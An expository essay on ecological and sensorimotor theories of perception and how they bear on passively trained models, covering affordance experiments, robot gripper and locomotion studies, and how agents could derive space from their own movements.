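# Sensorimotor and ecological theories of perception applied to passively trained models

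## Two theories that tie perception to action, and the question for trained models

Ecological psychology and sensorimotor contingency theory both connect what an animal perceives with what it can do. The American psychologist James J. Gibson developed the first over several decades and set out its final form in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published the second in 2001. Both theories are about animals that move around, look about and handle things. Much of the training of large AI models involves none of this activity. Engineers collect text, images or sensor readings, and a training procedure adjusts the model until it predicts them well. If Gibson, O'Regan and Noë are right about where perceptual categories come from, it is unclear which categories such a model should learn, particularly when the data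 come from instruments, such as satellite radar, that resemble no human sense.

### Gibson's ecological theory

Gibson began his account of vision with the light, whereas the orthodox psychology of his day held that the eye delivers bare sensations and the mind adds meaning to them. Wherever an observer could stand, light arrives from all sides after reflecting off the surrounding surfaces, and this light has a structure, which Gibson called the ambient optic array. His unpublished note *On the Concept of the “Visual Angle” in an Optic Array* describes the sky as filling one broad angle and the earth another, with the earth's angle dividing into smaller and smaller ones without limit. A point of observation need not have an observer in it, according to the commentary *The Ambient Optic Array (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 5)* (2026), so a camera can occupy one too. In another unpublished note, *“Information”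 in Visual Theory*, Gibson argued that the information for vision is in the light, outside the observer, who only has to attend to it.

When the observer moves, the angles in the array change, but some relations among them do not. Patterns that stay constant as sensory input changes, and that carry information about the surroundings, are called invariants. Mossio and Taraborelli (2008), in *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*, give the cross ratio as an example. For four fence posts A, B, C and D in a straight line, one metre apart, the ratio (AD × BC) / (AC × BD) is (3 × 1) / (2 × 2), or three quarters. In a photograph taken at a slant, the gaps might shrink to 6, 2 and 1 centimetres, but the ratio is still three quarters: (9 × 2) / (8 × 3). Someone walking past the fence sees every gap change while the ratio stays the same, as long as the posts don't move. The ratio therefore carries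 information about rigidity, though Mossio and Taraborelli add that more complex cases need more than this one number.

Gibson concluded that perception is direct, meaning that the perceiver picks up an invariant and does not have to infer the object behind it. He then extended this claim from shape to usefulness, an extension he called radical. He had coined the noun "affordance" in the 1960s, and in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of the 1979 book, he defined it as what the environment offers an animal, for good or ill. More narrowly, an affordance is a possibility for action that the environment offers a particular creature or machine, such as a step it can climb. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, extended and rigid relative to the animal, so a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If the surface is also about knee-high, it affords sitting,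 whatever its colour and texture. An affordance does not depend on the observer's needs, so a postbox affords posting letters even to someone who has none to post.

For Gibson, a stone can be a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or part of a wall, and none of these uses rules out the others, so affordances do not sort objects into fixed classes. Action-relative categories, which group things or situations by what some agent can do with them, therefore overlap, and one object can belong to dozens. Gibson also supposed that the environment may offer ways of life that no species has yet adopted, an idea that applies equally well to machines.

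The claim that light carries information about usefulness is harder to defend than the claim that it carries information about shape. A sceptic will say that we can see a berry's shape but have to taste it to find out whether it is good. Gibson replied that a combination of invariants is itself an invariant, and that a visual system able to extract simple invariants may also extract complicated ones. On this account, usefulness could in principle be seen, but Gibson's reply does not show that the required pattern exists in the light for any given affordance. Mossio and Taraborelli note that Gibson gave many examples of invariants but no explicit definition, and that critics have attacked the theory on this point more than on most others.

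### O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, started from a different question, which was why seeing feels the way it does and why it feels different from hearing or touch. They argued that finding the place in the brain where a picture of the world forms would not answer this, because nothing about a nerve impulse in itself makes it visual. Instead, the senses differ in how their input changes when the perceiver moves. Turning the eyes shifts the image on the retina, stepping forward makes it expand, and a blink wipes it out. Blinking has no effect on sound, which grows louder as the head approaches its source. O'Regan and Noë call the regular ways in which sensory input changes when the perceiver moves or acts sensorimotor contingencies. On their account, to see is to explore the surroundings using a practised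 mastery of these contingencies.

A sponge, for example, feels soft to someone who presses it, finds that it gives way, and is ready for it to give further under a harder squeeze. No single sensation in the fingertips amounts to softness. This mastery is know-how, and few people could write down the rules they have mastered, but they quickly notice when the rules change. O'Regan and Noë mention new glasses, which for a while make the room seem to distort whenever the wearer's head moves.

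They also compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables, so that the screens and dials no longer make sense. The engineers can work out which control moves the vessel and which lights belong to which sensors by pressing buttons, pulling levers and watching what changes. How far would they get if someone else had the controls and they could only watch the dials?

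People can see without moving. Observers can pick out a target picture even when a new picture appears every 125 milliseconds, which is too fast for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë treat this as an exception and suggest that people recognise familiar pictures from a few distinctive features. As evidence, they cite an experiment by O'Regan and Tatjana Nazir in which observers had to learn three unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters. Each symbol disappeared as soon as the observer's eyes moved. Learning took hundreds of trials, and afterwards observers often failed to recognise a symbol only half a degree from where they had learned it. But they did learn, and their irritation at the vanishing symbols may explain part of the difficulty. The experiment is stronger evidence that movement makes learning faster and more general than that real seeing requires movement.

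O'Regan and Noë describe their own theory as a general framework, which nobody can test directly. Mossio and Taraborelli judged in 2008 that the sensorimotor approach had not yet become an empirical research programme, whereas ecological psychology had produced four decades of experiments.

### Where the two theories part

Nobody disputes that action is useful for perceiving. Turning around, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015), changes what there is to see. The dispute is over whether action is only a means of getting information or is itself part of perceiving. Gibson held that the information is in the surroundings and movement reveals it, while O'Regan and Noë held that the perceiver's activity is part of perceiving. O'Regan and Noë presented this as a difference of emphasis and said they fully endorsed Gibson's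 view of the information available to a perceiver. Mossio and Taraborelli think the disagreement is more serious, and in *On the relation between the enactive and the sensorimotor approach to perception* they trace it to Gibson's realism about information.

Their argument is easiest to follow with a formula that Mossio and Taraborelli adapt from earlier work by David Philipona and colleagues. Let M be the motor commands an agent sends out, E the state of the environment and S the sensory input. The commands put the body into some position, φa(M), and the body's position together with the environment determines what the senses receive:

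S = φb(φa(M), E)

An ecological invariant is a pattern in S. The cross ratio, for example, is the same whether the observer walks past the fence, rides past it in a cart, or stands still while the fence moves. A sensorimotor invariant is a pattern in how S varies with M, so it ties a change in the input to the movement that produced it.

A video file contains S but not M. If Gibson is right, the recording still contains most of what there was to perceive, but if O'Regan and Noë are right, it lacks one of the two ingredients of perception, and a learner would have to recover M somehow or do without it.

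Gibson's theory is less favourable to learning from recordings than this suggests. Invariants specify an animal's affordances only in relation to what that animal can do. A film of a staircase shows the proportions of the steps, but it doesn't determine whose legs to compare them with. Gibson also expected an animal to pick up invariants on the scale of its own body more easily than others, and a model without a body has no such scale.

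### Trained models and foreign categories

A passively trained model learns from recorded data that it had no part in choosing or causing. Examples include a network that learns to fill in missing patches of satellite images and a language model that learns from web pages, at least until its developers start training it on the results of its own outputs. An agent acts through its effectors, which are the parts it uses to change the world or its own viewpoint, such as a hand, gripper, wheel or coil. Different effectors make different distinctions useful, and some of those distinctions will be of no use to a human body. A foreign category is an action-relative category whose boundary no action of the unaided human body picks out.

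Categories can differ from human ones in three ways. The first is a *shifted boundary*. A robot vacuum cleaner may roll over a door threshold one centimetre high and get stuck at one of three centimetres, while a person steps over both without noticing. Step height matters to both, but their limits differ. The second is a *new dimension*, a scale that the human body does not use. An induction hob heats a pan only if the base responds to a magnetic field, so two steel pans can look and weigh the same and yet only one will get hot. The third is a *missing category*. A kitchen chair and a plant stand with the same four legs are the same obstacle to the vacuum cleaner, which does not sit and so has no category for things to sit on.

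People can still understand a foreign category. They understand magnetism, for example, with the help of compasses and physics lessons, but they are unlikely to look for magnetic differences among saucepans unless something prompts them to.

The difficulty of recognising such categories matters for "microscope AI", a proposal for getting knowledge out of a model without letting it act. Evan Hubinger (2019) describes the proposal in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which is his interpretation of Olah's views and not Olah's own statement. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks. Developers would train a predictive model on a large body of data and inspect it with interpretability tools (methods for finding out what a network has learned). People, or some automated procedure, would then act on the findings. In Hubinger's example, an ordinary user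 of Google Translate wants translations, while a microscope user would want all the knowledge of language implicit in the system. The method is therefore of little use to people who cannot understand what they find. A shifted boundary should cause them little trouble, since they already know the scale. They could mistake a new dimension for noise until somebody compares it with the right instrument, and they could keep searching for a category that the model does not contain. On Hubinger's account, Olah doubted that microscopes would be competitive with agents. Olah also guessed that concepts become clearer as models improve, up to roughly human level, and after that turn "quite alien". His guess links alien concepts to capability, whereas Gibson's theory and O'Regan and Noë's would link them to bodies and senses, in which case they could appear even in quite weak models.

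### Four cases

Whether to expect foreign categories depends on where the data come from and on whether the learner acts.

| | Learns by watching | Learns by acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Human data** (text, photographs, ordinary video) | A model trained on web pages and pictures | A household robot with cameras and a gripper |
| **Non-human data** (radar, infrared, magnetic readings) | A model trained on satellite recordings | A probe that steers by radar and moves objects with a magnetic coil |

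A model that watches human data learns from sentences that people wrote and photographs that people took, mostly of things people use. It could learn the category of seats without being able to sit. *Human affordances in models trained on text and images* reviews the evidence. A robot that acts on human data has its own body, and its gripper or wheels should shift some category boundaries. *How what an object affords changes with the body that acts* covers this case and also applies to the probe. Both theories suggest that the probe would develop the most new dimensions. It would also have to make sense of unfamiliar sensors by moving, a problem discussed in *How an agent can derive space from its own movements*. *Whether learning to perceive requires moving oneself* directly compares watching with acting.

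The theories give the least guidance about a model trained on non-human data, the subject of *What models trained on satellite data represent*. Human bodies did not shape the readings as they shape photographs, and the model has no body of its own. Its groupings must come from regularities in the data and from whatever the training procedure rewards. *Which situations a passive predictor treats as the same* and *How actions are inferred from recordings, and what is missed* examine that process for human and non-human data. Some of the resulting groupings may look strange to a human reader yet correspond to nothing that any agent could do. Such groupings would not be foreign categories, so strangeness alone is not enough to identify one.

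## How what an object affords changes with the body that acts

In 1979 Gibson tied affordances to the animal's body, but he gave examples and no measurements. The American psychologist William Warren supplied measurements in 1984 with a study of stair climbing, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists as the first published experiment specifically on affordances. Stairs are the simplest known case of a body setting the boundary of a category. They are also a useful starting point for machines, because two people of different heights are easier to compare than a person and a robot.

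### Stairs and doorways

Warren varied the height of the riser, the vertical part of a step, and asked people to judge by eye which stairs they could climb. Tall people judged higher risers climbable than short people did, but both groups put the limit at about 0.88 times their leg length. *Climbability*, a page from the University of Oklahoma Health Sciences Center, defines leg length here as standing height minus sitting height.

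At that ratio, someone with 75-centimetre legs can climb a riser of up to 66 centimetres, and someone with 95-centimetre legs can climb one of almost 84. The same ratio therefore predicts that a ledge 75 centimetres high is a step for the second person but an obstacle for the first.

To check that people were not simply agreeing on a wrong answer, Warren compared their judgements with the boundary predicted by a biomechanical model of how human legs move, and the two matched. He also measured the energy people used in climbing. The riser height they preferred by eye was close to the one that required the least energy, at about a quarter of leg length. The body seems to affect which stairs look comfortable as well as which look possible.

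Warren and Whang applied the same approach to doorways in 1987. People walked through gaps between 35 and 70 centimetres wide and turned their shoulders when the gap was narrower than about 1.3 times their shoulder width. That threshold is 52 centimetres for someone with 40-centimetre shoulders and 65 for someone with 50-centimetre shoulders. A person can walk straight through a gap only slightly wider than their shoulders, so the 1.3 includes a safety margin, whereas 0.88 is an estimate of the actual limit. Franchak and Adolph (2014) object that researchers define these critical points in very different ways, such as the smallest doorway that allows passage or the highest barrier that makes people duck, which makes studies hard to compare.

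In a 1987 study of sitting and stair climbing, Leonard Mark examined eye height as a way for people to judge the height of a surface relative to their own legs. On level ground, the horizon line crosses objects at the height of the observer's eyes. A ledge that reaches halfway to that line is half as high as the eyes, and eye height is a fair guide to leg length. In a photograph, the horizon marks the height of the camera instead. People usually hold cameras near their own eye level, so a model trained on photographs might learn a roughly human scale without having a body, though satellite images would not help it do so.

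The value of 0.88 belongs to human legs and not to legs in general. A rough sketch of the geometry shows why. The climber stands on one leg, of length L, and lifts the other thigh, of length T. The lower leg, of length S, has to hang roughly upright so that the climber can shift weight onto the foot. If the thigh could fold straight up, the foot would reach a height of

R = L + T − S

With a thigh of 0.44 L and a lower leg (including the foot) of 0.56 L, this comes to 0.88 L. Real hips don't fold quite that far, and climbers gain a little height by rising onto their toes.

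A robot with legs 30 centimetres long, and with human proportions and range of movement, could climb steps up to about 26 centimetres high, including an ordinary household stair of 18 centimetres. If its hip stopped when the thigh was horizontal, the foot would rise only 13 centimetres, the length of the leg minus that of the lower leg, and the household stair would be too high. Two robots with legs of the same length could therefore differ in which stairs they can climb. A wheeled robot would need a different constant, based on the radius of its wheels. The constant relating leg length to climbable height also varies among people, since researchers who studied older adults had to add leg strength and flexibility to the model.

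### What kind of thing an affordance is

Psychologists and philosophers broadly accept that climbing depends on both the stairs and the climber. They disagree about whether climbability belongs to the stairs.

The psychologist Michael Turvey and his colleagues argued in 1981 that what an object affords changes with the body that acts. They described affordances as dispositions, properties that show only in the right conditions. A window pane is fragile even if nothing ever hits it, and a staircase is climbable even if nobody is there. The climbability of the stairs is paired with the animal's ability to climb, which they called an effectivity. According to OECS, this has been the standard view ever since, and most experiments are based on it.

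Stoffregen (2003, reprinted 2018), in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System*, concluded that affordances are properties of the animal and its environment taken together. Stoffregen thought dispositions were a poor foundation for a theory of affordances because a disposition always shows itself in suitable circumstances, as sugar always dissolves in enough warm water. If affordances worked this way, a person able to climb stairs would climb every climbable staircase they came to. Stoffregen also held that the number of actions open to an animal at any moment is unlimited, and an animal cannot perform them all.

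The philosopher Anthony Chemero proposed that an affordance is a relation between a feature of the environment and an ability of the animal. In the same way, "taller than" is a relation between two people, not a property of either one. A supporter of Turvey's dispositional view could reply that suitable circumstances include a wish to climb. That view still has defenders, and in *Perceiving Potentiality*, the philosopher Barbara Vetter uses contemporary metaphysics to develop a new version of it.

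The two views differ in how they describe a model without abilities. Suppose a model trains on thousands of films of people on stairs and becomes good at predicting who will get up which staircase. On Turvey's view, it has learned about affordances, just as it could learn that glass is fragile without breaking any. On Chemero's view, it has learned how stairs relate to other agents' abilities, and nothing affords climbing to the model itself. Such second-hand knowledge is ordinary, and OECS cites evidence that even young children can correctly judge what other people can do.

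I would not expect this difference to affect what anyone finds inside the model.

 

If a model's pictures show kerbs but no climbers, both views lack a body to compare the step with. On Turvey's view, a kerb has one disposition to let a spaniel up, another to stop a wheelchair, and countless others, and nothing favours any of them. On the relational view, an affordance is a relation between an object and a body, and the body is missing. Under either view, the model needs a source of information about the body, perhaps agents whose behaviour appears in its data or a description that its designers supply.

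The dispute matters for affordances that no existing agent can use. Some who treat affordances as dispositions think a disposition can exist before the conditions for showing it do. If so, a model could contain a category suited to a machine nobody has built, and that category would already correspond to an affordance. On Chemero's view, it would correspond to one only when something had the ability to act on it.

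### Human labels and robot grippers

Robots often learn where to hold objects from datasets in which people have marked the parts that a human hand could grasp. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026) tested how well such labels suit a robot, using two labels from an existing dataset of household objects and tools. "Grasp" marks parts such as handles, and "wrap-grasp" marks rounded parts that a hand can close around, such as the side of a mug.

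The robot was a simulated UR5e, a common six-jointed arm, with one of two parallel-jaw grippers. The narrow gripper opens to 85 millimetres and the wide one to 140. Yaseen and colleagues placed each object on a table in 200 different poses. For every candidate point in the region that people had labelled, the robot tried five approaches. A trial counted as a success if the gripper reached the point, closed without a collision and lifted the object stably. If at least one of the five trials succeeded, the point kept its human label. Otherwise, the researchers relabelled it as background.

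They then trained a network to predict the surviving regions from a cloud of 2,048 points representing the object's shape and a list of 21 numbers describing the robot. Four of the numbers describe the space the arm can reach, five give the gripper's dimensions, and twelve give the upper and lower limits of the six joints. The network uses this list to rescale and shift its internal features at three stages, so the same mug can produce different features for different robots.

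For comparison, Yaseen and colleagues trained a network without the 21 numbers. They scored both networks by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and correct regions as a percentage of the total area the two regions cover. For wrap-grasp, the network with the numbers scored 65.12 and the one without them scored 64.32. Averaged across both labels, the network with the numbers scored 1.18 points higher.

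This gain is small and does not support the paper's conclusion that prediction "must be conditioned on the robot". Yaseen and colleagues point out that the two robots differed only in how far their jaws opened, so most of the 21 numbers never changed. They expect larger gains from more varied bodies but have not yet tested this.

The comparison between grippers gives stronger evidence. When Yaseen and colleagues trained a network on the narrow gripper's trials and tested it on the wide gripper, it scored 26.63 for wrap-grasp, against 63.26 for a network trained on the wide gripper. More than 99 per cent of the points it marked were correct, but it found only about 27 per cent of the points it should have marked. The narrow gripper had failed to close around most objects, so its trials contained few successes to learn from. Transfer from the wide gripper to the narrow one worked better, because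 the wide gripper can do everything the narrow one can, and more.

Some of the objects show where the boundaries fall:

| Object | Width of body | Can the 85 mm gripper wrap it? | Can the 140 mm gripper wrap it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | 68 mm | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller mug | 81 mm | Yes | Yes |
| Larger mug | 93 mm | No | Yes |
| Large food can | 103 mm | No | Yes |
| Pitcher | 149 mm | No | No |

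People who label mugs have no reason to distinguish one 81 millimetres wide from one 93 millimetres wide, but the narrow gripper can hold only the smaller. This is a clear example of a shifted boundary. However, the table's answers come from a simple geometric rule that may be too coarse. Under this rule, the narrow gripper cannot grasp the larger mug at all, although a mug usually has a thin handle, which the gripper might be able to hold.

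The robot tried only points that people had already labelled as graspable, so its trials could shrink the labelled region but never extend it. If parallel jaws can hold a thin edge or awkward corner that no annotator thought of, the study would have recorded it as background.

### Policies trained across many bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) covers a much wider range of bodies. Its researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The robots also differed in size, proportions, joint limits and the number of knees on each leg. For each robot in the training set, the researchers trained a separate expert to walk by trial and error. They then trained a single policy, a network that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands, to imitate all the experts. This policy also received a description of every joint.

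Training on more bodies improved walking on unfamiliar ones, while adding data from a small, fixed set of bodies soon stopped helping. After training on 817 of the robots, the policy controlled two real robots it had not trained on, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees, the robot walked with a stable limp.

The researchers also used t-SNE to plot the list of numbers that the policy computes for each robot before it computes commands for individual joints. This method reduces each list to a point on a two-dimensional map and is designed to keep similar lists close together. Humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots formed separate clusters. Within each class, the robots separated mostly by number of knees, with finer groups for differences in proportions and joint limits.

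These clusters categorize robot bodies, not the world around them. The policy receives the joint descriptions as input, so some clusters may just reproduce that input. Knees do change how a robot has to walk, and the policy may group robots partly for that reason, but the map isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart. All the robots walked on flat ground in training, so the policy had little in their surroundings to categorize.

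A better test would put the same bodies in front of steps, gaps and slopes. An 18-centimetre step might then produce numbers close to those for a wall when the robot is small, and close to those for a flat floor when it is large. That would show that the policy groups its surroundings by what each body can do.

A policy's internal numbers may depend on how engineers describe a robot as well as on the robot itself. A description file must specify which direction of rotation counts as positive for each joint, and the choice is arbitrary. Malladi, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Is Not Its Description*, rewrote such files without changing the robots, and converted the sensor readings and commands to match. They then tested three policies of a type called MetaMorph, which takes a description of the robot's body as input. Rewriting the files cut the average score for walking forward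 on 80 familiar robots from 4,030.6 to 51.6. The average was 1,489.6 on 98 unfamiliar robots described in the usual way, so the policies did worse with a new description than with a new body.

Reversing the positive direction of some joints was enough to cut performance to 3.6 per cent of its original level. Changing which joint angle counts as zero left 97.7 per cent. The skill was still there, because performance returned in full when Malladi and colleagues converted the numbers back. Training with randomly chosen directions raised the share retained under reversal to 80.6 per cent but reduced ordinary performance by about a tenth.

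The reversal changes no affordances, because the robot can still do exactly what it could do before. It does change the sensorimotor contingencies as the policy receives them, because the same movement now reaches the policy with the opposite sign. The MetaMorph policies had mastered the contingencies under only one sign convention. Malladi and colleagues did not test the thousand-body policy in this way, so anyone who wants to infer categories from its clusters should first check that the clusters stay the same when the same movements are described differently.

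Other work on robot arms also suggests that policies learn less about bodies in general than their training might imply. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on reaching for a target and pushing a block. The policies could cope with a new arm with the same structure as the training arms but different dimensions. New structures and new combinations of familiar parts remained difficult.

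The wider evidence on transfer between robots is uneven. In *What Transfers in Robot Learning*, He and Xu (2026) graded one claim from each of 185 papers. In 145 of them, the comparison isolated the thing that was supposed to transfer, but only 15 of those reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

### Effectors less like hands and legs

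Grippers and mechanical legs differ only modestly from the human body, so people can guess much of what they will do by looking. This is harder with magnetic coils. In a tokamak, a machine for fusion research, coils hold a cloud of electrically charged gas, or plasma, away from the walls, and a controller acts by changing the currents in the coils. The natural action-relative categories would group plasma states by what those changes can still achieve. One boundary might separate a drift that the coils can correct from one that has become too fast for them. How alike two states look to a person might not show whether they fall on the same side of that boundary.

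Both theories give reason to expect categories like these in a controller that has learned its task well. But a controller might perform well using a smooth formula, without sorting states into groups, so good control is not evidence of such categories. Researchers would have to inspect the controller and check whether any internal groupings follow the limits of the coils. The gripper and walking studies cannot settle this. He and Xu's survey mainly covers arms and legs, with some flying, underwater and soft robots, so it does not show whether anyone has examined a plasma controller in this way. A simulated agent that lives among sounds, described in *How an agent can derive space from its own movements*, has an even less familiar body.

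### Tools and instruments

People extend their bodies with cranes, microscopes and remote-controlled arms, so it may seem that no category stays unfamiliar to them for long. Gibson included tools among the things an environment offers. Parakh and colleagues note that people easily work out how to operate machines as different as cars, coffee makers and arcade claw machines.

Experiments support part of this objection. When people judged whether they could cross an expanse on crutches, their judgements reflected both their leg length and their ability to do it, and became more consistent with practice. Whether someone in a wheelchair can fit through a doorway depends on the width of the chair. A person who operated the narrow gripper by remote control for a week would probably learn to tell which mugs were too wide for it. The jaws set the 85-millimetre limit whether they are a robot's hand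 or a person's tool. People can also do some of this in imagination, and *Human affordances in models trained on text and images* describes what happens when they imagine a cat-sized or elephant-sized body.

People still need a prompt, as they did with the magnetic differences among saucepans. The people on crutches had crutches to practise with, but someone studying a model trained on radar may have no device that acts on the difference the model has picked up, and may not know what to build until they have some idea what that difference is.

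Instruments that only measure reveal less than tools that act. A compass converts magnetic direction into the position of a needle, which the user reads with ordinary eyesight. The user learns that a difference exists, but not what anyone could do with it. With a magnetic crane, the user also learns which things in a scrap heap the crane can lift.

Tools also add to the categories that a model could learn from human data. People have written about magnets, ovens and ships, and photographed themselves using them, so a model can learn which pans work on an induction hob without having a hob. Human data also cover things that people can only do together, such as carrying a sofa, an example given in OECS. Many of the categories in these data therefore have boundaries that no single body without tools would pick out, and a model could learn a foreign category from people who had already found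 it.

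## How an agent can derive space from its own movements

In the gripper and walking studies, engineers described each robot in millimetres and joint angles, so no robot had to find out that its jaws and a mug occupy the same space. The engineers in O'Regan and Noë's underwater vessel example had only unlabelled controls and unlabelled lights. Several researchers, including O'Regan, have worked out mathematically what an agent in that position could learn about space by sending commands and recording the signals that come back. Their results matter for foreign categories because the space an agent derives depends on the movements it can make.

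### Changes that movement can undo

In the 1890s, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested that we know space through changes in sensory input that we can cancel by our own actions. These are called compensable changes. If a red ball moves one metre away from you, the image on your retina changes, but you can get the old image back by walking one metre after the ball. If the ball turns green, walking won't bring back the red.

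In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) explain why an agent needs such a test. An agent that knows nothing about space can only tell changes that accompany its own commands from those that occur while it keeps still. Both groups include spatial and non-spatial changes, since the agent may move its eye or alter the eye's sensitivity, and an object may move or change colour. But moving the eye and moving the object can have the same effect on the input, so moving one can cancel the effect of moving the other.

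Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, used this to calculate how many dimensions an agent's space has. In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied a more robust version to a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers, in an environment of nine light sources. The algorithm sent 300 motor signals and received 300 sensory signals, all scrambled, with nothing to indicate which sensory signals came from an eye and which from a whisker.

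With the surroundings still, the rat's movements could change the input in 14 independent ways. Six came from the position and orientation of the head, three from the orientation of each eye, and one from the amount of light entering each eye. With the rat still, the nine sources could change the input in 27 ways, three for each source. If the two sets had nothing in common, together they would make 41. The algorithm found only 35, so six ways of changing the input belonged to both:

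14 + 27 − 35 = 6

A rigid object in three-dimensional space can move in six independent ways: it can shift along three directions and rotate around three axes. When the algorithm sent the commands it had found, the head moved as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

This result does not depend on how the signals are encoded, as long as the encoding loses no information. Philipona and colleagues give the example of a light sensor of unknown design near a single lamp. Its readings could be on any scale, but they will be equal at equal distances from the lamp. The MetaMorph walking policies failed when researchers reversed the sign of some joints, but this method would find six dimensions under either sign convention.

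### Matching old readings with new ones

An agent can know how many dimensions space has without knowing what a displacement is. Terekhov and O'Regan (2013), in *Space as an invention of biological organisms*, showed how an agent could construct displacements from its own records. Their simplest agent is a tray containing one light sensor, which a muscle slides from side to side. A second sensor responds to the muscle's length and supplies the agent's body sense. This body sense is a distorted measure of the light sensor's position, and the agent has no other measure of it.

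Suppose, for example, that the light sensor can stop at six places, numbered 0 to 5, and that the body-sense value at each place is the square of the place's number. The agent receives the squares but not the place numbers. It scans the scene and records the light reading at each body-sense value. Then the whole scene shifts two places to the left, and the agent scans again. Later it repeats the process with a different scene and the same shift.

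| Body sense | Scene A, before | Scene A, after | Scene B, before | Scene B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In scene A, the reading 5 appears at body sense 4 before the shift and at 0 afterwards. The reading 1 goes from 9 to 1, the reading 6 from 16 to 4, and the reading 9 from 25 to 9. The agent stores these pairs of body-sense values as a function, which Terekhov and O'Regan call φ (phi):

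4 → 0, 9 → 1, 16 → 4, 25 → 9

The light readings in scene B are different, but matching them produces the same four pairs. For example, the reading 6 goes from 4 to 0, and the reading 4 goes from 9 to 1.

To see why, let π(x) be the body sense when the light sensor is at place x. After the scene shifts d places to the left, the sensor finds at place x − d what it used to find at x. If no two places in the scene look alike, equal readings always link these two places. The agent knows the places only through its body sense p, so the function it stores is

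φ(p) = π(π⁻¹(p) − d)

In the example, this is (√p − 2)². The formula depends on the agent's body sense and the size of the shift but not on the brightness of the scene, so the same φ works for every scene.

The agent can also chain these functions. The φ for a shift of one place takes 25 to 16 and 16 to 9, so applying it twice takes 25 to 9, as the φ for two places does. The one-place φ also takes 1 to 0. The body sense changes by 9 in the step from 25 to 16 and by only 1 in the step from 1 to 0, but the agent can infer that the steps are equally long because the same φ covers both. *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2019) used this to correct the distortion in a simulated agent's body sense. After 191 displacements, the corrected values were close to proportional to the light sensor's real position.

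### A sliding retina

In their main 2013 simulation, Terekhov and O'Regan used a square tray with a small retina that could slide in two dimensions. Eight sensors on the tray supplied the body sense, and nine light sensors covered the retina. The agent scanned a scene of 200 point lights, jumped to a new position and scanned again. It then paired the body-sense values from the two scans at which all nine light readings agreed to within 0.005.

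This procedure produced 8,281 φ functions, one for each jump destination on the researchers' 91 × 91 grid. A coarser grid would have given the agent fewer functions without changing what it could learn in principle.

Terekhov and O'Regan then tested whether the functions could do the work of spatial knowledge:

- *Displacement.* The agent scanned a ring of lights before and after it moved. It then had to recognise the same displacement when a ring, square, triangle or star moved from a different starting point. It succeeded with all four shapes.
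- *Unchanging medium.* The agent jumped while a ring of lights either kept its shape or stretched or shrank by up to 50 per cent along one axis. In the raw readings, a stretched ring could look more like the original than an unchanged ring did after the jump. The agent could still tell whether the ring had changed, by checking whether any φ accounted for the new readings.
- *Relative position.* The agent travelled to a destination in one jump, and then in two, three or four shorter ones. The researchers replaced the scenery each time, so that it could not recognise the destination by its appearance. By chaining φ functions, the agent could tell which routes ended close to the same place, though errors accumulated as the number of jumps increased.

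In the first two tests, the researchers set the threshold for a match so that the agent would be right in 90 per cent of cases when the difference was tiny. The tests therefore show that φ functions contain the necessary information, but don't measure the agent's accuracy in general.

The agent also needs a way to ignore changes that are not displacements. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2016) describes pilot runs in which the scene both shifted and stretched. The resulting functions had less than 3 per cent as many pairs as those for a pure shift, and they varied greatly from scene to scene. A simple rule that keeps only functions with many pairs would remove nearly all the functions from these runs.

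### An agent that cannot turn and an agent among sounds

The retina in this simulation can slide but cannot turn. If an arrow in the scene rotates from pointing up to pointing right, the agent cannot restore its earlier readings by sliding the retina, so it has to treat the rotation as it would a change of colour or shape. Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that position is spatial for this agent but orientation is not. The agent would therefore lack a distinction that people make between an object that has turned and one that has become something else. They derive this conclusion mathematically, and none of their three tests includes a rotating scene.

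The space an agent derives depends as much on how objects around it move as on how it can move itself. Laflaquière and colleagues simulated an eye that could turn, facing an object that could only slide. Turning the eye could not cancel the sensory changes caused by the sliding, so the agent's space did not include rotation. They also describe an agent that can move only within a plane and watches an object move in depth. The agent would register this movement as a change in the object itself, much as people watching a rotating four-dimensional cube see a solid that keeps changing shape.

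Terekhov and O'Regan's other agent cannot move through space. It consists of a single hair cell, which vibrates most strongly at one frequency, and a muscle that changes this frequency by stiffening or loosening the cell's attachment. Its surroundings are continuous notes and chords. The agent scans a chord by sweeping through its tuning range and recording how strongly the cell vibrates at each setting. If the chord then shifts in pitch, the agent can match the old readings with the new ones, as the tray agent does with light.

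Moving a chord in pitch multiplies all its frequencies by the same number. If notes at 200 and 300 hertz rise to 300 and 450, the agent can recover its earlier readings by retuning everything to one and a half times its previous frequency. The same retuning works for any other chord that rises by the same interval, so one φ again works for every scene. The musical scale is this agent's unchanging medium, and the interval between two chords is their relative position. Terekhov and O'Regan compare a piece of music, as this agent would experience it, to a silent film in which objects appear, move around and disappear.

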